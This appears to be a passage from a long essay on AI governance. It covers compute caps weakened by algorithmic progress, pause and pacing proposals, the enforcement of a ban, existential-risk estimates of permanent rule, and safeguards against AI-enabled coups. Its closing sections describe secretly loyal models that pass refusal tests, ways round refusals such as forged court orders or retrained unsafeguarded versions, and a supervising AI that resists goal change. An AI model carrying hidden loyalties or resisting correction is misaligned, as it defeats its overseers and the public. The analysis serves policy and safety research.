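Suppose governments agree that nobody may train a model using more computation than Colossus 2 could do in three months. Faster chips wouldn't weaken this rule, because it limits the amount of computation, but better methods would, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then after five years a model trained at the limit will be as capable as one that would have needed 3⁵, or 243, times the limit at the start.

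Threefold is a rounded figure. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Redoing the calculation with the eight-month estimate gives 2 to the power of 7.5, or about 181. The last column below shows how many H100s would then match what all of Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, can do now.

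| Compute needed for a given ability | Gain after five years | H100s to match Colossus 2 after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 20-fold | about 3,000 |
| Halves every 8 months | 181-fold | about 35 |
| Falls threefold a year | 243-fold | about 19 |
| Halves every 5 months | 4,096-fold | less than one |

The 2012–2023 rate is probably out of date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a sharp acceleration in AI since about the summer of 2026. The evaluation group METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated from OpenAI's records that the company's models' errors in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Models also improve when developers use more compute, so this figure can't be used directly as the rate at which compute requirements are falling. But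 if the compute needed for a given level of performance were now falling tenfold a year, a fixed limit on compute would, after five years, allow training equivalent to using 100,000 times as much compute today.

The table may exaggerate, at least in its lower rows, because it assumes that the trend continues for a decade and that tricks discovered on huge training runs work equally well on small ones, which some may not. Still, enforcers would have to lower the limit every year to hold AI ability constant. They might begin by watching a few dozen sites that are visible from space and end by looking for 35 chips in a garage, which Cottier and Bye's methods would not help them find.

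The same arithmetic applies to a rival state. A country limited to the computing power of one Horinger would need about two and a half years of progress at the eight-month rate before it could train what Colossus 2 can train today. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind as long as the leader keeps advancing, but if everyone has agreed to stop at some limit, the rival will catch up to it.

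Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, expects progress in AI methods to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talented people move to other industries (*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, 2023). If the compute needed fell 1.2-fold a year instead of threefold, the limit would take about 30 years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in five. However, a ban on large training runs alone might not slow progress this way, because companies could use their existing AI to search for cheaper methods. The ban would probably have to cover research as well.

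### Proposals for limits

The oldest detailed proposal would give the job to an AI. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a system somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, while working to abolish disease and scarcity. Humans would choose its goals at the start, and it would then make the decisions, with a strong inhibition against doing anything most people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

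Goertzel meant the arrangement to be temporary, with the Nanny required to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. But it would also have a strong inhibition against changing its own goals, so if it misread the instruction to hand over, people would have to persuade it of its mistake, and Goertzel wanted it to be open to such persuasion. The plan is an odd kind of human hegemony, because it would postpone succession for up to two centuries by immediately putting humans under an AI's supervision. That AI, only slightly cleverer than people, would have to hold back far stronger systems as they became cheaper to build.

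The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but doesn't set out how to implement one. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement is only a few lines long and doesn't name anyone to judge whether either condition has been met. A government that turned it into law would have to choose a judge, and that choice would strongly affect when the prohibition ended. It might never end if a dozen eminent dissenters could block a consensus, but if a ministry could declare one, it might end as soon as a company the ministry favoured was ready.

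Amodei (2026) proposes a much milder plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He instead proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, compulsory testing, independent evaluators inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and restrictions on models whose abilities have outrun their safeguards.

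The speed limit is the newest part. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait would end automatically unless officials extended it, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage that gives "a qualified agency" discretion to lengthen it substantially. The government could also block a release, or training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A block could become permanent because it would last until somebody showed that safety had caught up. A wait could become permanent only if officials kept extending it. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

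Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He models the wait on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The delay is small partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

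Anthropic has begun with less and will wait 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this causes a delay of two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low, because research would continue in the meantime.

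Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day delay so short that he is almost lost for words. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and criticised Amodei for wanting to slow down to 50 instead of stopping the car. He now thinks 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50. Even if each of the next six generations of models were delayed by 14 days, the total would be only 84 days. Lifland also wants a much longer delay, starting with an immediate pause and then a serious attempt at an agreement with China, because he thinks many years of slower progress are necessary and America's lead is much shorter than that.

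Other critics worry about who would hold the controls. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, runs the company that is winning it. Amodei's legislation would give the government the final say, which partly answers the objection. It would also let American states impose stricter rules, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports. This would make the limits hard to lift all at once, because a company in a strict state would still be under that state's rules if Congress repealed the federal law.

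On the same day, 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The companies would decide, at least at first, and the limits would move as safety and human abilities improved. Any limit could become permanent, depending on the evidence, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Of the four proposals, theirs most openly accepts human hegemony over AI as a possible final state.

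The big advantage of limiting ability rather than compute is that better methods don't weaken the limit. But someone has to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid models from going below a certain number.

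Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, or training by reward. This is his most troubling point, because a company could keep its model's perplexity above the limit and still make it better at hacking or planning. The limit would then change how companies build stronger AI without stopping them.

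### Would a long ban need a world government?

Of these proposals, only Goertzel's involves anything like a world ruler, but many people think a lasting ban would need one. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, fears that the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny". Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI, thinks an indefinite pause would probably require "a worldwide police state", since it would otherwise fail in the long run. The table of chips shows why. If research can move to the country with the weakest laws, and a dangerous system will eventually run on a personal computer, someone must be able to inspect every computer in every country to enforce a ban.

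Heninger quotes both of them and thinks they have overlooked how often dull regulation succeeds. His example is nuclear power in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer profitable. Someone told in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023 might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an Orwellian state. (Heninger admits that these dates are not quite fair, since they run from the start of work on one plant to the completion of another, and a third plant, begun in 1973, was not complete until 2016.) The rules applied only in America, yet research slowed around the world, and countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970.

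Heninger also cites geoengineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into some kinds. When a scientist in China altered the genes of human babies, the authorities arrested him. Heninger argues that invention happens in a few places and depends on an unusual combination of money, skill and law. If regulators shut down one of these clusters, it seldom reappears elsewhere. Copying is far easier than inventing, so it is much easier to stop a technology from appearing than to stop it from spreading.

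That last argument was a better reason for optimism about AI in 2023, when he wrote, than it is now, because much of what a rival needs to copy already exists. His list also includes a serious failure, since the Soviet Union signed the treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. Nuclear power is a rather easy case, because a country that gave it up could burn coal and gas instead and did not have to fear that a neighbour with more reactors would conquer it. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and regulation limited the number of countries that had them to about ten, which would not amount to a ban in the case of superintelligence.

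In partial reply, Heninger argues that although AI research is easy to do remotely and its products are easy to send, governments can prosecute researchers where they live, and most proposals regulate hardware, which comes from a handful of companies. He also thinks politicians hear promises of enormous wealth much as they hear the hype about every other technology. That no longer seems true of the politicians who matter most, since American data centres are doubling in size every seven months.

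Ord said in July 2026 that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. He thinks that if progress is gradual, leaders will see for themselves what systems just short of superintelligence can do, and will want to protect their own families and countries. Sceptics, in his view, assume that the danger will always look as abstract as it does now. He also thinks that racing is not a safe alternative. If the United States came close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack first.

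Ord illustrates how an AI treaty might be verified by recalling how the United States and the Soviet Union got rid of some of their nuclear bombers. They sawed the planes in half on the runway and pulled the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see. Two countries could similarly destroy equal numbers of chips. Ord argues that someone had to think for a long time to come up with this method, whereas many people who say that no one could verify an AI treaty have thought about it for less than a day. The comparison is limited, though, because new ideas can't make a bomber 181 times more powerful in five years, as they could with AI.

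Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. Development resumes automatically after a pause, but a moratorium continues until society decides there is a compelling case for ending it. This is the reverse of Amodei's waiting period, and it deliberately makes permanence more likely. Ord sees that it could go wrong, for example if companies stockpiled chips and waited just below the limit, ready to race when it lifted. It might also become easier to maintain as investors lost interest and people came to see the research as shameful. He points out that nobody inspects every laboratory for human clones, and most researchers don't want to make them.

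Heninger acknowledges that his evidence on how long controls can last is mostly about pauses of around 50 years. Barnett concedes that existing institutions might hold AI back for that long but thinks doing so for a thousand years would take something more dramatic. Heninger doubts that a police state would do any better and thinks a modest regulator that people trust has a better chance. He argues that each generation has to convince the next that an institution deserves to continue, and that a police state will not maintain itself if even the elite stop believing in it.

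That argument fails for an institution staffed by loyal AGIs, which would not need convincing in each generation, though it is a good argument about every institution that humans have staffed. A ban that people enforce can end when they change their minds, and over a thousand years they probably would. The government in the opening case could have loyal AGIs enforce its ban instead, and would never have to win the argument again. For a ruler who wants the ban to last for ever, this is the best reason to take enforcement away from people.

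## How the risk is assessed in work on catastrophes

A permanent ban on stronger AI might save humanity from a misaligned AI or deprive it of most of what its future could have held. People who study existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, have to judge which of these effects a given regime would have and how the regime compares with extinction. Their disagreement about a few people ruling everyone else is mostly over how likely it is, but they also disagree about whether humanity ruling over more capable minds would be a catastrophe at all.

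### Stagnation, flawed futures and dystopia

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, based on whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens afterwards. Technological maturity is the stage at which a civilisation's productive power and control over nature are close to the maximum achievable. In extinction, humanity dies out before reaching that stage. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches it. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a dismally and irreversibly flawed way. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

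The rule of a few people could fall into any of these classes except extinction. If the government in the opening case conquered the world and froze technology to protect its doctrine, the result would be permanent stagnation. If it instead let its AGI invent everything and used the inventions to enforce the doctrine, the result would be a flawed realisation. If a free and fully developed civilisation fell to a dictator after ten thousand years and never recovered, that would be subsequent ruination.

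Human rule over more capable minds is harder to classify. An elected world government that banned superintelligence might never reach technological maturity, which would be permanent stagnation by Bostrom's definition. But human-level AGIs might slowly invent everything a superintelligence could. The ban would then only delay maturity, and the question would be whether a mature world without superhuman minds was badly flawed. Faggella, who wants a successor to surpass us, would presumably say it was, while Aguirre, who wants to keep the future human, would not.

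Bostrom defines existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", so the end of human rule might not count as an existential catastrophe if conscious, flourishing AIs replaced us.

Ord uses a simpler scheme in *The Precipice* (2020). A catastrophe can leave a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, Ord divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, such as that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want the system and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia most people want it, and in an undesired one nobody does.

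A dictator could move his regime from one of these kinds to another without changing any laws. It would begin as an enforced dystopia, with police and prisons, and become a desired one if he then filled the world with people designed to approve of him, as MacAskill imagines.

The entry illustrates an undesired dystopia with an imaginary society described by the writer Scott Alexander. One rule requires everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and a second requires everyone to join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but it survives because nobody dares to be the first to stop. A regime with AGI wouldn't need its citizens to fear one another. If an AGI kept enforcing an unamendable doctrine after its last believer had died, the system would be one that no human wanted or could end.

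Whether a ban on succession produces a dystopia depends on what one values. Permanent human rule over AI might prevent one of the entry's desired dystopias, a world described by Bostrom in which AIs or digital copies of people take over more and more work until no conscious being is left. But the same entry points out that a classical utilitarian could also see a dystopia in a world where everyone lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. If that world never changed, it would miss out on nearly all the happiness it could have contained. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might reach the opposite verdict on both worlds, and might not consider the unconscious one a catastrophe because it would contain no suffering.

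### Where AI-risk lists put a loyal AGI

People who classify AI risks tend to sort them by cause, and a dictator with an obedient AGI fits awkwardly into the usual categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, distinguishes three categories: misuse, in which people deliberately do harm with AI; misalignment, in which the AI pursues the wrong goals; and systemic risk, which arises from the way AI fits into society and which no single actor intends.

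Grey and Segerie classify concentrated power and value lock-in as systemic risks. This fits the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which nobody plans. It doesn't fit a case in which a chief executive secretly trains an army's drones to obey him, which is misuse by Grey and Segerie's own definition. They accept that their categories overlap, but someone who looked only for plots or only for social trends, such as a state's slowly growing dependence on AI, could miss the other.

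In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid the problem by listing "human takeover" as a danger separate from AI takeover. They argue against the view that everything will go well if AI does what its makers intend, because a human takeover could still follow.

Grey and Segerie class AI-assisted authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, meaning that humanity could still recover. They class a totalitarian regime as existential, alongside extinction, only if it is stable and nobody can remove it. Evidence that power is becoming concentrated is therefore not enough to establish an existential risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might end civilisation, holds that anyone arguing that a catastrophe would follow must explain how a group's influence becomes harmful and why the available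 ways of correcting it would fail. It also warns that spreading AI widely isn't automatically safe, since dangerous abilities may then be harder to monitor.

### Working out an expected loss

An assessor can estimate the risk by breaking the question into steps. In its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours asks whether totalitarian regimes will arise in future, whether one could dominate the world, and whether it could last for ever. To compare the risk with extinction, the assessor also needs to estimate what share of the future's value such a regime would destroy. Multiplying the chances of the three steps by that share gives the expected loss.

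The numbers in this example are invented. There is a 10% chance that some group captures AGI, and a 20% chance that such a group then rules the world, so the chance of a global regime is 2%. Half of such regimes are permanent, and a permanent one destroys 80% of the future's value. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8% of the future's value. If extinction would destroy all of that value, the risk from such a regime is as serious as a 0.8% chance of extinction.

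Doubling any one of these inputs doubles the result, so the input that matters most is the one that could be furthest from the truth. The table changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. Its ranges are invented too, though they roughly follow the disagreements between people who argue about permanence.

| Input | Low value | Expected loss | High value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
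| Chance of a global regime (2%) | 0.2% | 0.08% | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that it is permanent (50%) | 5% | 0.08% | 90% | 1.44% |
| Share of value lost (80%) | 10% | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

The chance of a global regime affects the answer most, because the highest value in its range is 50 times the lowest. Raising the chance of permanence can at most double the answer, because the example already sets that chance at one half. Permanence would matter much more to an assessor who shared Hanson's scepticism and started with a 5% chance of it.

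The last row may be too narrow, because a regime could be worse than nothing. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill thinks that the people likely to become world dictators are more prone than average to sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and so more likely to do things like torturing their enemies for entertainment. If a regime created enough suffering to outweigh everything good in its world by two to one, the loss could be well over 100% of the future we would otherwise have had. With a loss of 300%, the example's expected loss would be 3%.

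The chance of lasting used in the multiplication should be the chance that a regime would last given that it had managed to take over the world. The overall average can be too low, because the loyal AI that made the takeover possible would also make the regime last. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to align with its owner's goals. If it is easy, a global regime has a 4% chance of arising and a 90% chance of lasting. If it is hard, no regime can arise, and one that somehow did would have only a 10% chance of lasting. The averages are 2% and 50%, as in the example. But a regime can arise only if alignment is easy, so the chance of a permanent one is half of 4% × 90%, or 1.8%, and the expected loss is about 1.4% instead of 0.8%.

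The same calculation is much less useful for human rule over more capable minds. Suppose there is a 10% chance, an invented figure, that humanity permanently bans such minds while governing itself well. A successionist who thinks a successor civilisation would be worth a hundred times as much as a human one would say the ban loses 99% of the possible value, for an expected loss of 9.9%. Someone who values only a human future would say it loses nothing, or would count it as a gain if it prevented extinction. Better evidence about chips or treaties could improve the estimate of the ban's probability, but it couldn't settle how much value a ban would lose.

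### What the regime is compared with

All these sums treat extinction as a total loss, but MacAskill doubts that it is. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth died, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If these replacements would on average be as good as we would have been, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than these sums suggest.

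Extinction would then destroy about a quarter of the expected value. A regime that destroyed 80% would be more than three times as bad, if it also kept any replacement from taking over. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think an alien civilisation would be worse than a human one, which would narrow the gap. But his point also applies to a misaligned AI, which would probably build its own civilisation after taking over. Anyone who calls that a catastrophe is judging one kind of civilisation to be worse than another, and it is hard to see why they should not judge two human regimes in the same way.

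An assessor could also ignore the far future and count only people now alive. A regime that fell after a thousand years would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future, so the example counts it as no loss, even though it would harm the people who lived under it. 80,000 Hours says that totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century.

Caplan calculates the expected cost of such a risk in his 2008 Econlib post, using a standard figure of $10 million for a life. A one-in-a-million risk to seven billion people then has an expected cost of $70 billion, so a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing the risk is worth $70,000. On this approach, the estimate depends mainly on how many people a regime would kill in its first few decades, and its permanence hardly matters. One reader objected that the end of civilisation would also prevent "a potentially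 billions-of-years-long future", which Caplan's calculation leaves out.

Caplan also worries that reducing one risk could increase another. In one scenario he describes, exaggerated fears of doomsday become the excuse for a world government, which then turns totalitarian. The earlier example shows how such a government could do more harm than good even if the fears were justified. Suppose a new world authority cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raises the chance of a global regime from 2% to 5%. The expected loss from such regimes rises from 0.8% to 2%, which slightly outweighs the benefit. If the chance rose only to 4%, the authority would do slightly more good than harm. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

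### The published estimates

Few people have published numerical estimates of these risks. Ord thinks some avoid it because they don't want to be held to a figure, but he writes that he would "love to be pinned down". The estimates below are of different things, so they are not comparable.

| Who | What might happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan, Econlib | A totalitarian world government emerges in the next 1,000 years and lasts 1,000 years or more | 5% |
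| 80,000 Hours | Perpetual totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years | "much lower" than 5% |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | An existential catastrophe in the next 100 years from any of five "other" human-made risks, including dystopia | about 2% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend | about 23% |
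| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | A society could be stable for a trillion years, given AGI and setting aliens aside | at least 20% |

Caplan says his estimate involves "complexity and guesswork", and he made it in 2008, long before the present generation of AI. He based it on his reading of why past regimes fell, and on how longer-lived leaders, the absence of freer countries and better means of controlling people could keep future regimes from falling. If the risk is the same in every century, his 5% over a thousand years comes to about 0.5% per century. Someone who expects AGI within decades would place most of the risk early in that period.

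80,000 Hours disagrees with Caplan's 5% estimate, but the two are partly discussing different events. 80,000 Hours describes his figure as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", although a regime that lasted only a thousand years would satisfy Caplan's wording. A reader could consistently accept 5% for a thousand-year regime and a much lower figure for a perpetual one.

Ord's 2% is even harder to interpret. Michael Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that it covers nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments as well as dystopian scenarios, and that Ord does not divide it up. Ord separately gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned" AI, but Aird can't tell whether this includes an AI that faithfully serves a power-hungry owner. If it does, the 10% includes part of the risk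 of a permanent dictatorship; otherwise the 2% must cover all of that risk, unless Ord left some of it out.

Even so, Ord's figures suggest that dystopia deserves more attention than it gets. He puts nuclear war and climate change at about 0.1% each. Five risks share the 2%, so at least one must be 0.4% or higher. Aird guesses that dystopian scenarios may be one of the larger risks. Ord says any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and Aird finds even that surprisingly confident.

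Multiplying the last two rows would not give the chance of a lasting tyranny, because the 23% includes controllers who might govern well or later give up power, and the 20% concerns only whether such stability is possible.

In his best-known estimate, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average, so the figure is not a probability. In a simple example, the future will be worth either 100 or nothing, with even chances. If this century's events removed a third of the variance, a very well-informed observer in 2100 would put the chance of the good outcome at about 79% or about 21%, depending on how the century had gone. Either would be a large shift from 50%, but the outcome would still be undecided.

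The figure includes good changes as well as bad ones. A constitution that made a just society almost certain to last would reduce the variance as much as a dictatorship that made a just society almost impossible. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to things other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans, so by his estimate these account for more than a sixth of all the variance. They include the concentration of power and institutions enforced by AGIs, but also the settlement of space and people's ability to edit their own values. Neither the third nor the sixth is therefore an estimate of the risk of tyranny.

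He supports the estimate with a chain of judgements. When he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive growth in technology and industry, and he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest. Its leaders would have the means and a motive to entrench themselves, as rulers have tried to do throughout history. One of his examples is Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The crusade is good evidence that powerful people try to permanently control what others believe, but weaker evidence about how often they would succeed, since the Church that destroyed the Cathars lost much of Europe to Protestantism two centuries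 later.

Agreement between estimates of existential risk would be weaker evidence than it seems. Aird, who compiled a database of these estimates, warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers and talked to one another at length. Ten similar figures from people who read the same books might provide little more information than one. The estimates in the database also cover different periods, and some concern extinction while others concern existential catastrophe more broadly.

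### What official and company assessments measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the latest edition of a summary of the science on AI safety that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts contributed to it, including advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control, which is one way human rule over AI could end, has its own section under malfunctions.

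The International AI Safety Report 2026 has no separate section on the rule of a few people over the rest. Its two sections on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, and "autonomy" here doesn't mean freedom from a ruler. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the autonomy section as covering how AI changes the way people practise and maintain their skills. This could still matter for gradual disempowerment, since officials who lose their skills will find it hard to check an AI's work. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, does list concentration of power among the wider impacts the report reviews.

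The writers know about the danger. Their group includes Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Finnveden, and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The report's treatment of the danger may instead reflect its purpose, which is to bring together scientific evidence on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. Researchers can test whether a model helps a novice with a biological weapon, but they can't stage a coup as an experiment.

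Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act too early may adopt useless measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Permanent rule is an extreme case, because conclusive proof that a regime could not be removed would come only when it was too late to remove it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, also concentrates on dangerous abilities and behaviour. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies' own frameworks from that year listed similar risks. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, and Google DeepMind covered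 both of these as well as cyberattacks, manipulation and misalignment. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary.

Several of these tests are relevant to capture, though none was meant to measure it. A model that could manipulate millions of people would be useful to a president who wanted to win every election. A model that could do AI research on its own would let a chief executive do without the engineers who might object, so a threshold for automated research is probably the closest thing in these frameworks to an early warning. But a test of ability gives the same result whoever owns the model. A model gets the same hacking score whether its owner is a bank that wants to repair its systems or a general who wants to disable the capital's communications.

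Outside ratings can have the same gap. Grey and Segerie reproduce grades from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for the summer of 2025, which assessed how well seven companies were preparing for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, Google DeepMind got a D minus, and the other five, including OpenAI, failed. The grades took account of each company's strategy and its research on alignment and control. A company that solved both problems would deserve an A, but it would also have the AI its chief executive would need to seize power.

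To assess that danger, someone would have to establish who commands the AI as well as what it can do. Outsiders can already work out how long the public waited for a model of the same class as Mythos, and count how many developers have come close to the leading models. They would find it much harder to learn how many people inside a company can use its best model without safeguards, or whether one executive could retrain it without anyone else's approval. For a government, an assessor would need to know, among other things, how much of its army could fight without human soldiers and whose orders the machines would follow if a court and the president disagreed. These facts could be used to revise the chance of capture in the first step of the calculation. They would help less in judging whether a regime could last for ever, and not at all in judging what a world without superhuman minds would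 be worth.

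## Safeguards, and whether they entrench something themselves

Most proposed safeguards aim to prevent human hegemony in the first sense, the rule of a few people over everyone else. But some would also strengthen human hegemony in the second sense, the rule of humans over more capable minds, because they involve training AI to accept human correction.

Many of these safeguards depend on the people they restrain. Davidson and colleagues, who give the most detailed list of remedies against coups, admit that a powerful leader could remove many of them before seizing power. They still expect the remedies to help, because many plotters may be opportunists. A chief executive may never plan a coup if it would first mean dismantling several security systems in front of the staff who run them.

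### Models that refuse

An AI-enabled coup needs AI that will take part, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a laboratory's security or build a secret loyalty into another model.

Anthropic has written a rule of this kind for Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Refusing to help with the most flagrant attempts is a hard constraint, which no argument should override. In less obvious cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are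 acting openly. If Claude becomes convinced that helping one side gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

OpenAI relies more on rules. The red-line principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) state that its models should "never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as crimes against humanity. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the red lines did not change. The new text warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants or what society should choose.

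OpenAI had explained its reasons earlier, in *our approach to the model spec*. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a fair worry about private power. But a plotter can look for a harmful act that a list of rules leaves out. If the model uses its own judgement instead, he can try to deceive it, perhaps with a forged court order.

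Refusal has other limits. Claude's hard constraints restrict only its own actions and don't require it to stop anyone else, so a general Claude refused could try another model. Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution for Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also has specialised models that don't fully fit it. If a developer sold an army a model with different rules, Claude's published constitution would not protect people from that army.

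A model may also fail to recognise a coup from one conversation. Finding a flaw in a network is the first step in both repairing and attacking it, and a plotter's early moves may look like ordinary lobbying. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to keep logs and review them later, alongside information about each user's job. Reviewers might then notice a pattern the model had missed, such as someone in the sales department spending a month studying the army's communications.

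A company's leaders can rewrite its rules and retrain its models. They may not need to announce the change, because researchers routinely retrain models, and any of these experiments could produce a version without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission to use such versions, or not creating them. A government can't change a supplier's terms by itself, but it can find another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its demands.

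### Audits and resident evaluators

A model could refuse every suspicious request in testing and still be secretly loyal to someone. To detect this, auditors would need to examine the model's internal workings and training data. Ideally, they would also see the training code and its full change history, because inserting a sophisticated loyalty may require unusual techniques that leave traces there.

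Developers can make tampering harder by giving each stage of training to a different team and having several people review all the code. They can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code computed from its weights, and store it in several places. If anyone later changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. But the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that someone inserted during training, because it would be computed from weights that already contained the loyalty.

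Both companies have given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

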